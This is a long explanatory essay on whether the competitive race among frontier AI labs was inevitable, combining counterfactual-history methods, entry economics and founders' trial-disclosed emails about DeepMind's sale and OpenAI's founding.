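# Was the race between frontier AI labs inevitable?

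## The labs, the race and what "inevitable" could mean

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The number of such labs has grown since about 2015, and many now compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of their founders said at the outset that they wanted to avoid such a race. Some observers think the technology is so valuable that a race would have happened whoever founded the labs. Others attribute it to the choices of a few people. A third group thinks a race would also have happened with different founders, but later and on different terms.

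All of them are arguing about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. To judge such a claim, we need to know something about who built what and when, be clear about what people mean when they call the race inevitable, and have some way to test statements about events that never happened.

### The labs from 2010 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, a chronology in the magazine R&D World. It covers the founders and their quarrels in much more detail than investors and chips, so it is better evidence for dates than for causes.

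| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for about $500 million |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others found OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a far larger language model than its predecessors |
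| 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 2023 | New labs include Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China |
| 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead; the best Chinese open-weight models follow some months behind |

This history centres on the large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network predicts the next word in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of numerical parameters to reduce the error slightly. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings to turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

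Compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, matters because scaling (using more compute, data and parameters) reliably improves models, but each improvement takes a large increase in scale. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) summarises the standard finding that prediction error falls as a power law in model size and data. With the exponent it cites for size, about 0.076, a model ten times as large has only about 16 per cent less error. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that opened the field's modern period, on two graphics processors in a bedroom. The data centre that Musk's company SpaceX leased to Anthropic in May 2026 holds more than 220,000 of them.

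Three American companies led the field in 2026. Testifying under oath that April in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, with his own company, xAI, trailing. He had little reason to overrate his competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also counts three leading American companies and contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. Many of the Chinese labs publish open weights, releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or adapt it.

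Estimates of how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones depend on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own combined index. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, reported a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months for Chinese labs, which are under pressure from export controls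 and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

By any of these figures, other labs can follow a leader within a year. That is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks, because following is easier than leading. Musk conceded at the trial that xAI had "partly" trained its model Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. A short lag between two labs therefore cannot show that the second would have made the same advance without the first.

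### Four claims in one

The statement that the race was inevitable runs together four claims:

1. Someone would build advanced AI.
2. Several labs would build it.
3. Those labs would race.
4. All of this would happen about when it did.

Here, "race" means competition in which each lab speeds up, or accepts more risk, because it expects rivals to get there first. A lab might, for example, shorten its safety tests or bring forward a release because it fears coming second. Several labs can exist, and even sell competing products, without racing in this sense.

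Each claim on the list includes the one above it, so none can be more probable than its predecessor, and a person can accept the top of the list while rejecting the bottom. Suppose an engineer thinks somebody was 95 per cent likely to train a capable language model, because processors kept getting cheaper and researchers published their methods. Researchers also change employers easily, so the engineer puts the chance of several such labs, given one, at 90 per cent. The engineer gives a race only a 40 per cent chance even with several labs, because they did not have to fear each other. If the leading labs had all belonged to old companies with profitable products to protect, they might have tested at length and released slowly. Given a race, the engineer puts the chance of it happening on roughly the real schedule at 30 per cent, because the timing depended on a few expensive bets on scaling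 that nobody had to make before 2020.

Multiplying these figures gives an 86 per cent chance that several labs would build advanced AI, a 34 per cent chance that they would race, and a 10 per cent chance that the race would come when it did. The numbers are invented, but the view they describe is coherent. Someone who held it could truthfully say both that the arrival of several AI labs was close to inevitable and that the race was not.

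The claims also require different evidence. If several groups independently discovered the same methods, that supports the claim that several labs would have built advanced AI, but it is not evidence of whether those labs would have cut their testing to get ahead of one another.

### Inevitability as robustness

The most useful definition of "inevitable" that evidence can bear on is robustness. An outcome is more inevitable the more past events could have gone differently without preventing it. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, set out the philosophical version of this idea, in which an event is more necessary, and less contingent, the less sensitive it is to initial conditions.

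Scholars have also debated whether the First World War was inevitable, as Levy (2015) describes in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that the war would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The historian Paul Schroeder replies that avoiding it would have taken too many changes, each too hard to make. Both accept that the assassination set off the crisis, but they disagree about how much else would have had to change to prevent the war.

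Robustness does not depend on determinism, the belief that each state of the world allows only one later state. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, draws possible histories as lines running through time. In one drawing, lines that start close together spread apart; in another, they converge on the same place. Both drawings can be deterministic, and whether an event was inevitable depends on which one the real world resembles. So a strict determinist may regard the AI race as contingent because a slightly different 2013 would not have led to it. Someone who believes in pure chance may still regard the race as inevitable, if it would have happened however the chance events turned out.

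Inevitability is better measured by the share of plausible alternative histories, starting from a chosen date, in which the outcome still occurs than by the number of changes it survives, since anyone can list a thousand changes that make no difference. The answer is therefore relative to choices such as the starting date. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, accepts that necessity, understood as causal sensitivity, belongs to historical explanations and not to history itself. The answer also depends on how the outcome is described, because "some race between AI labs" survives many more changes than "a race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic".

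The answer also depends on the starting date. Bouterse links contingency to path dependence, in which early choices make some later outcomes easier to reach and others harder, and remarks that on the contingent view the science of 2065 was far more fixed in 2015 than in 1915. Likewise, a race between AI labs could have been far from certain in 2010 and very hard to prevent by 2023. People who seem to disagree about whether the race was inevitable may only be thinking of different years.

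In *Contingency and History*, Sterelny (2016) asked why some historical paths are fragile and others robust. A command structure, in which a few people decide for everyone below them, can make a path fragile. A process that runs through a whole population under stable institutions, where no single decision has much effect, can make it robust. AI since 2010 has had both. A lab that does what its founder wants is a command structure, while the market in which hundreds of investors and thousands of researchers choose between labs is a population process. Much of the disagreement over whether the race was inevitable is about which of the two decided the outcome.

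### How to test a what-if

Counterfactuals are hard to avoid because a causal claim nearly always implies one. Many historians distrust them nonetheless. E. H. Carr thought them entertaining as "parlour games" but too arbitrary, speculative and self-serving to explain anything. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that when nobody can run an experiment, an analyst can check whether one event caused another by comparing other real cases or by imagining the same case without the supposed cause. There has been only one race between frontier AI labs, so an analyst has to rely heavily on the second method.

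In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published six criteria for reasoning well about historical counterfactuals. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses each one, and Levy reorganised and extended them. Four rules matter most for the AI race.

**A useful what-if changes as little as possible.** A missed shot at Sarajevo leaves the rest of Europe in 1914 as it was. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required so many other changes that, as Levy points out, nobody could isolate democracy's effect on the Cold War. Fearon therefore expected small causes, such as specific policy decisions, to make better what-ifs than large ones, such as nationalism. For the AI race, we can usefully ask what would have happened if Google's managers had declined to buy DeepMind, but not if nobody had expected AI to make money,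 because that would require changing too much else.

**A counterfactual should change only what could really have gone otherwise.** The best sign is a record that people at the time considered the alternative and came close to choosing it. If they passed it over because they lacked the means, or because it would plainly have done them more harm than good, Levy does not count it as a small change. Fearon disagrees in part, arguing that whether a cause had to occur has no direct bearing on whether it produced the effect, and that "it could not have happened otherwise" is no objection to a counterfactual in itself. Virmajoki's commentary helps reconcile the two views, since a far-fetched counterfactual can still reveal a cause, but only a realistic one can show that history was contingent. The question about the AI race is whether it was contingent, so the rule applies in full.

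A counterfactual argument should trace each step that follows from the imagined change. Fearon's main requirement, which he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is cotenability, which means that the imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument holds fixed. When the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads, he broke this rule by supposing that engineers would have developed the motor car sooner. Jon Elster replied that people with the technology for cars would also have had the technology for railroads. Long chains of events are also a problem because the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it soon becomes unlikely even if each step is likely.

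**If one event had not happened, another might have led to the same outcome.** Many accounts treat the 1965 Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku as an important cause of the escalation of the Vietnam War that followed. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought such incidents were like streetcars: "if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Levy uses the term "redirecting" for events that would have pushed history back on course, including deliberate acts. Lebow describes a Europe that stays at peace without the assassination, but Levy objects that German leaders would have seen Russia growing stronger and had even more reason to start a war before it was too late.

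In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), Lebow himself found many of the proposed criteria for counterfactuals too restrictive. He argued that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both rest on assumptions, a chain of logic and the available evidence. That is a fair reason not to demand more certainty about what might have been than ordinary history offers.

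The rules do guard against known biases. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more likely once it is known, favours the view that the race had to happen. Expertise does not prevent bias. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics rejected near-miss scenarios that undermined their preferred theory of the past and embraced those that protected it. This could affect both people who blame a few founders for the race and people who blame the market, in opposite directions.

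### If Google had not bought DeepMind

The sale of DeepMind to Google makes a good test case because another outcome was under discussion at the time. According to R&D World, in late 2013 Musk, already an investor in DeepMind, and Luke Nosek of the venture fund Founders Fund tried to assemble a rival bid. They spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles, but the bid failed. A different outcome would have required only a handful of people to decide differently about one sale. It is harder to judge how close the bid came to succeeding. An improvised offer competing with Google's cash does not look like a narrow miss, and if DeepMind's founders rejected it because it lacked funding, the alternative is less realistic.

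Much also depends on what would have happened to DeepMind without the sale to Google. If Musk's group had bought it, Musk would have controlled the leading lab and had little reason to help found OpenAI, which he and others meant as a counterweight to Google. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it would have needed another source of money for compute, and Musk might have funded it instead of a new lab. If another large technology company had bought it, Musk would have worried about that company as he did about Google, and something like OpenAI would probably still have followed.

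The version that does most to prevent a race is the one in which Musk's bid succeeds. Even then, the race disappears only if OpenAI never starts, the people who built it don't gather elsewhere for the same purpose, no other lab trains a model like GPT-3 around 2020, no other company releases a chatbot with a comparable effect, and the labs that do exist feel no pressure from one another. If each of these five conditions has a generous 80 per cent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 33 per cent.

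Some of these steps look weaker when one considers what would have stayed the same if Musk, rather than Google, had bought DeepMind. Google would still have had Google Brain, its in-house research group, which published the transformer in 2017. It would also still have employed Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk recruited from Google to OpenAI and called the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Google would have had good reason to buy or build a substitute for DeepMind, too. Musk's ownership would not have guaranteed less competition either. At OpenAI in 2017, he pressed for majority equity and the right to choose most of the board, and the dispute ended with his departure. Under his control, DeepMind could have lost its researchers to new rivals, much as OpenAI later lost the founders of Anthropic.

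Removing the sale therefore barely weakens the claim that someone would build advanced AI, and only slightly weakens the claim that several labs would. It weakens claims about the timing more, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT both came from a lab that might not have existed without the sale. Whether the labs would still have raced is hardest to settle from this one case, because it depends on how soon somebody else would have trained a large language model and how a smaller group of labs would have treated one another.

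## The argument that a powerful technology draws in many labs

Without Google's purchase of DeepMind, several labs would probably still have built advanced AI. People who hold the structural argument think this would also be true after almost any other small change to the history. They think the incentives to build AI, and the knowledge researchers already had, would have produced a race whoever the founders were, and that a different sale or quarrel would have changed little except which labs took part.

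The argument has five premises: the prize is very large, researchers publish the key knowledge or take it to new employers, a newcomer can raise money and buy chips, no authority can keep newcomers out, and each actor would rather build the technology than be left behind.

### The five premises

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that if AI comes to outperform Nobel laureates in most fields, it is no great stretch to imagine AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses that use their products taking in about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion (summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of owning all of that would be worth about $30 billion.

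But a powerful technology attracts only people who believe in its value. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims when the company chose to invest. The argument therefore has to depend on how valuable investors expect the technology to be, which can change much faster than its actual value.

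Knowledge is hard to keep inside one lab. Google's researchers published the transformer for anyone to use. Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which interviewed him. He then left to co-found Anthropic. He calls the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple". If he is right, a few people who have seen it work can repeat it elsewhere.

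Published research lets new labs start, but it doesn't ensure that they catch up, because it also helps whoever is ahead. In an early 2018 email, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, warned that a lab that published its research but could not compete with Google might make things worse, because Google could easily copy each advance and use it at a far larger scale. Field lists the email among the trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

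OpenAI's early history shows that a newcomer can raise money, but with difficulty. Fortune (2024) reported that as a nonprofit, OpenAI raised under $45 million from Musk and a little over twice that from all other donors. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment at the start to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and by the end of 2018 he thought the lab needed billions a year. OpenAI later said it had to change its structure to attract enough capital. It then raised that capital, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and by June 2026 the company was worth $852 billion. The premise therefore holds best for labs willing to take money from investors who want a return.

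The claim that no authority can keep newcomers out is true of countries, but not of companies within a country. A national government could limit frontier AI to a few licensed companies, much as governments license banks, but no institution has that power over governments.

The argument for building rather than being left behind is that a lab does better by building, whatever its rivals do. If they hold back, building gives the lab a lead. If they build, the lab loses its place by holding back, and the technology arrives anyway. Game theorists call building a dominant strategy in this situation, even if every lab would prefer that none of them built. The argument assumes that the lab is too small to affect what the others do. If its restraint would let them relax, or its entry would make them hurry, the lab has to count those effects too.

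### Many labs and many countries

The claim that many labs would have appeared in the United States depends mostly on the spread of knowledge and the supply of money and chips. The federal government could have kept newcomers out, but it lacked the political will to create an authority that would do so. Amodei's proposals are consistent with this, since he thinks a common legal framework could handle the race between companies in democracies, and he blames the amount of money at stake for the difficulty of passing even simple rules.

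The claim that many countries would have entered the race depends mostly on there being no authority above them. Amodei argues that if companies in all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. But the claim also assumes that entrants can get chips, which is less certain for countries than for companies within one country. Amodei wants democracies to deny their rivals chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could hold those rivals back for a few years. This is consistent with believing that nobody can stop AI, since the rivals would only be delayed, but it does mean that a country that cannot buy chips cannot enter whenever it likes.

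Governments may not all prefer to race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but warn that the United States could provoke it to do so. If they are right, one country's belief in a race could help make another want to join.

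### Altman's email and Amodei's reasoning

Sam Altman gave one of the earliest and plainest versions of the argument before OpenAI existed, when he was running Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied the same evening that it was "[p]robably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails reproduces the exchange from the court file in *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and, in *The Tech Emails Files*, lists it among the documents from the 2026 trial.

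Altman's conclusion that the world should have a new lab depended on two beliefs, that AI was unstoppable and that Google could not be trusted as the sole leader. Someone who held the first belief but trusted Google could have joined Google, advised it, or left it alone. If Altman's distrust was specific to Google, then OpenAI's founding depended on which company happened to be ahead.

His next email, in June 2015, suggests that he would have objected to any company that led alone. He proposed a lab that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people had the technology. Musk had similar reasons. That November he proposed naming the lab "Freemind", to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's plan for a single controlling system.

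Altman's plan also allows a rough estimate of how many labs the available talent could have supported. He hoped to recruit many of the "top ~50" people in the field and wanted to start with seven to ten. If only those fifty could staff a leading lab, and each lab needed seven to ten of them, there were enough for five to seven labs in 2015, before anyone trained new researchers. That fits the claim that several labs could exist better than the claim that anyone with money could start one.

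*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), an account based on Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, reports that Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later pressed the American government to build the atomic bomb before Germany did. On this reasoning, once people know how to build a powerful technology, the careful have to build it before the reckless do. VandeHei adds that it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. The answer matters because fear of China supports one strong American effort, while fear of Altman is a reason to start a second American lab.

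Several people can apply the same reasoning to one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. If everyone involved believes that the technology is coming and that only they can be trusted with it, each has a reason to found a lab. This leads to many labs even if none of the founders is greedy, so long as ambitious people commonly distrust one another.

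### Dafoe's theory of competition

*On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, offers a general theory that fits this argument. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many historians and sociologists of technology used the term only to dismiss other people's work. When they studied closely how people developed the bicycle or the aeroplane, they found dead ends, rival visions and decisions that could have gone differently. Dafoe accepted these findings but thought they could not explain very long trends, such as the steady growth in the energy that civilisations use.

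Dafoe's explanation is that military and economic competition selects for groups that adopt useful tools. At first a group can use a new tool or ignore it. But groups compete for the resources they need to sustain and spread their way of life, and most have eventually faced an armed neighbour too. If one group gains an advantage from a tool, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Speaking in 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Dafoe said that technology opens the door and competition "forces us through". People can also foresee the pressure and act early, as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash.

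Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. This worked for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. Within about 15 years a new government had taken over and set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

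The case shows that outside pressure can overturn a society's choice about technology, but also that such a choice can last two centuries, at least on an island that is hard to invade. A theory that allows so long a delay cannot settle whether companies had to be racing to build AI by 2023.

The theory also doesn't predict how many labs there will be. Selection favours those who adopt a powerful tool, but a single lab that adopted it and bought all its rivals would fit the theory as well as ten competing labs would. The theory better supports the claim about many countries, because a country that falls behind usually survives and can try to catch up, whereas a company can sell itself to a competitor or never start.

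The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks societies quite likely evolve by some kind of selection, but he denies that this should change social scientists' methods very much. Dafoe also limits the theory's reach. He observes that scholars who study events up close tend to find that individuals mattered, while those who study centuries tend to find that they did not, and he thinks both can be right at their own scale. He explained his move to DeepMind partly by saying that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of key people at pivotal moments. The years from 2015 to 2026 are a very short period for a theory about civilisations.

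### When it pays to enter

Economic reasoning can help explain how many labs enter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the first lab to build AGI wins $1 trillion and the others win nothing. Each lab must spend $10 billion to compete, and all have the same chance of winning. With 20 labs, each has a 5 per cent chance and expects to win $50 billion, five times its cost. Labs keep entering until there are 100. Each then has a 1 per cent chance and expects to win $10 billion, exactly what it spends, and together they spend the whole value of the prize.

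Now suppose that one lab has a head start, which cuts a newcomer's chance of winning to 0.5 per cent. The expected gain before costs is then $5 billion, half the cost of entry, so nobody else enters even though the prize is as large as before. In general, entry pays only if the newcomer's chance of winning exceeds the cost divided by the prize, which here is 1 per cent.

| Newcomer's position | Chance of winning | Expected winnings | Cost | Expected profit |
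|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equal labs | 5% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| One of 100 equal labs | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Far behind a leader | 0.5% | $5 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $5 billion |
| Far behind, but copying is cheap | 0.5% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The structural argument therefore depends on early leaders having only a weak advantage, as well as on AI being very valuable. Value alone doesn't explain why many labs would compete, since a very valuable technology could just as well end up with one company that nobody dares to challenge.

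A company far behind the leader can still have reason to enter if copying is cheap, as the last row of the table shows, or if coming second also pays. If the newcomer far behind the leader also had a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion business as runner-up, it would expect another $10 billion and would enter after all. An established company may also enter to protect what it already earns. Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research when it invested in OpenAI.

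Musk, a founder who knew OpenAI well, greatly overestimated Google's lead in 2018. In January he told OpenAI's other leaders that the lab was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". On 26 December he put its chance of being relevant at 0 per cent without a dramatic change in execution and resources. No prize is large enough to justify competing if the chance of success is zero. Yet less than four years after the December estimate, OpenAI released ChatGPT and was ahead of Google in chatbots.

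This is good evidence that head starts are weak, although OpenAI did get a dramatic change in resources, from Microsoft. It shows that a well-funded lab with some of the best researchers could overtake Google, but not that any newcomer could. Musk's later experience fits this narrower reading. He founded xAI in 2023, although OpenAI was ahead, and three years later he still ranked xAI behind the three leaders.

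### Why the argument explains entry better than timing

Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or arguably from when people first controlled fire. Someone who accepted this claim in 1947, when engineers built the first transistor, still could not have told whether the first AI labs would open in 1980 or 2080. He also writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". This second claim is about the gap between the first lab and the next, and it needs its own evidence.

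Dafoe partly explains the timing. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them very useful. Once any doctoral student can afford the computing to run the experiment, he argues, somebody will probably find the breakthrough. The price of compute thus sets a window for the breakthrough, from when a rich backer can afford to try until nearly everyone can.

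The window for a discovery could be wide. If a decisive experiment cost $10 million in 2016 and its price halved every two years, it would cost about $78,000 by 2030, which many university groups could afford. The discovery could then come at any time in those 14 years. Knowing how often people independently make the same discovery at about the same time would help narrow that range. The reasoning applies better to ideas than to frontier models, because a student who can afford to discover a method may be far from able to train the largest model that uses it.

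Investors' beliefs also affect the timing. In the earlier illustration with equal chances, everyone was sure that AGI was possible. If investors think there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will work, the expected prize falls from $1 trillion to $50 billion, enough for five labs. If a successful product then raises their estimate to 80 per cent, there is room for 80 labs, even though the technology's eventual value and the cost of entry have not changed. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that uncertainty made OpenAI a risky investment in its early years, whereas investors now put money into "something we know works". Somebody had to take the early risk that produced the proof, and the structural argument does not predict when anyone would.

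### Founders who believed it

Many of the people who argue that the race was inevitable helped to start it. Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, believed that nobody could stop AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that if one company did not build AI, others would do so nearly as fast. He also writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document how predictably scaling improves AI systems, a finding that he thinks made further building unavoidable.

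A founder who believes that a race is coming has a reason to enter early, and doing so brings the race closer. The labs that follow seem to confirm the belief, even though they exist partly because founders acted on it. The belief may still be true, but the founders' agreement is not independent evidence that the race would have happened without them.

Dotson (2015) built on work about the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and applied it to Silicon Valley's case for innovating without asking permission. Critics of AI companies similarly complain that talk of AGI as a certainty discourages citizens from choosing something else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of actions that people consider. In reply to the general complaint, Dafoe argues that reformers also suffer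 if they misjudge what is possible, because they spend their effort on changes that competition will undo. Both the complaint and the reply concern the effects of believing in inevitability, so neither settles whether the belief is correct.

The behaviour of people who did not hold the belief is more informative. Microsoft invested although most of its staff doubted the technology would work. Hassabis, by VandeHei's account, expected scientists and global leaders to oversee AI's development in a single lab and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. He doubted the approach that OpenAI and Anthropic took and ended up sprinting "in a race he didn't want". These cases support the premise that competition draws in even those who are doubtful or unwilling. But Microsoft invested after OpenAI asked for money and showed results, and Hassabis began sprinting after OpenAI took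 the lead, so both cases show what happens once somebody has started a race.

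## The argument that a few people and decisions made the race

If competition draws in even unwilling people once a race has begun, it matters who began it. People who think the race was not inevitable attribute it to a handful of founders who distrusted one another. In their account, one careful lab was far ahead in 2014, a few people set up a rival because they feared that lab's owner, and the rival later split into more rivals.

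This account is unusually well documented. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in April 2026, made public many emails and texts in which the founders considered alternatives they then rejected.

### One careful project

In the early 2010s, many people who worried about AGI hoped that a single careful lab would get far enough ahead that it could go slowly. Some called this a "singleton" scenario, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world with one decision-maker at the top. Hassabis shared this hope, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind that draws on long access to its founder. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about the book, quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build safe superintelligence. His models were the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel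 *Ender's Game*.

In 2025 Hassabis expressed a similar wish when he called for an international research collaboration on AGI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Like the Manhattan Project, CERN brings the best researchers together on one project. But one government ran the Manhattan Project in secret, whereas more than twenty governments fund and run CERN together and its results are published. A lab like CERN might have reassured people who feared what one company would do with AGI. However, DeepMind was a start-up and needed more money than its investors would give.

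Peter Thiel, who had backed DeepMind in 2010, declined to invest more by late 2012. Facebook later offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. If compute was the deciding factor, the bid that Musk and Nosek tried to put together failed because they lacked the means to provide it, and Musk was less close to acquiring DeepMind than the story of the closet suggests.

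When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, they got Google to agree not to put their technology to military use and to set up an ethics and safety board. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board, which could give outsiders such as Musk a say in the leading lab without their building another one.

That lead looked enormous at the time. Musk told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk estimates, later published by OpenAI, that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. Sutskever was asking for money, so he had reason to make the gap look wide. But even if the Google Brain figure was ten times too high, Google Brain still had more than sixteen times as many processors as OpenAI.

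Other large companies were bidding against Google for AI researchers. Facebook had opened its own AI lab in 2013, and in February 2016 Brockman told Musk that it had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. But companies can compete for staff without racing to build AGI, and Zuckerberg apparently did not think AI was special enough to race for. Facebook's example supports the argument that the race was contingent, because the company had money, researchers and a lab but still did not set out to beat DeepMind to AGI.

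### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk testified at the trial that OpenAI exists because of a remark by Google's co-founder Larry Page. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports his testimony that he met Page in 2015 and found him too relaxed about the dangers of AI. Page, he said, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk adds that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

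If Musk is right, history depended on one conversation between friends. A change as small as a politer answer might have led Musk to stay close to Google and try to influence DeepMind from inside.

The timing makes this less convincing. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind in late 2013, so he was worried about who would control it before the meeting he described in court. His biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel itself to 2013, which would leave about two years between the insult and the lab. Musk also testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever. If so, the friendship survived the insult and ended over OpenAI. Altman had his own reason for wanting a lab outside Google, and his first email to Musk about it does not mention Page.

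Musk was much harder to replace than his reason for joining. In October 2015 Altman suggested that they start with a $100 million commitment from Musk, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Bill Gates had not committed any money, and Altman expected Zuckerberg to decline because he had his own lab. Musk also promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Without him, Altman might still have started something, but with much less money and less power to recruit. OpenAI would therefore probably still exist without the insult, but it might not if Musk had been too busy with rockets to join.

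### The safety board and the rival lab

DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX in August 2015, with Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attending. The board did not meet again, and by December both men were backing OpenAI. In the passages that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. He adds that OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall" to people who had hoped for a single project.

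A working board could have kept Musk inside the leading project, but the emails show that it was mostly too late by the August 2015 meeting. On 24 June, Altman had sent Musk a plan for a new lab, with a list of five people to govern it, and Musk had replied "Agree on all." To stop OpenAI, others at the August meeting would have had to talk Musk out of a project he had approved about seven weeks earlier. A better time was 2014, just after the sale, when Google could have given the board real powers and Musk had not yet found a partner. Even then, the board would have had to satisfy Musk, who had just failed to buy the company it was supposed to oversee.

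The new lab came closer to failing on the day it opened, 11 December 2015. A few hours before the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI large counteroffers "to try to kill it". Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. Altman also proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the day after the launch OpenAI gave each of its founding researchers $100,000 more.

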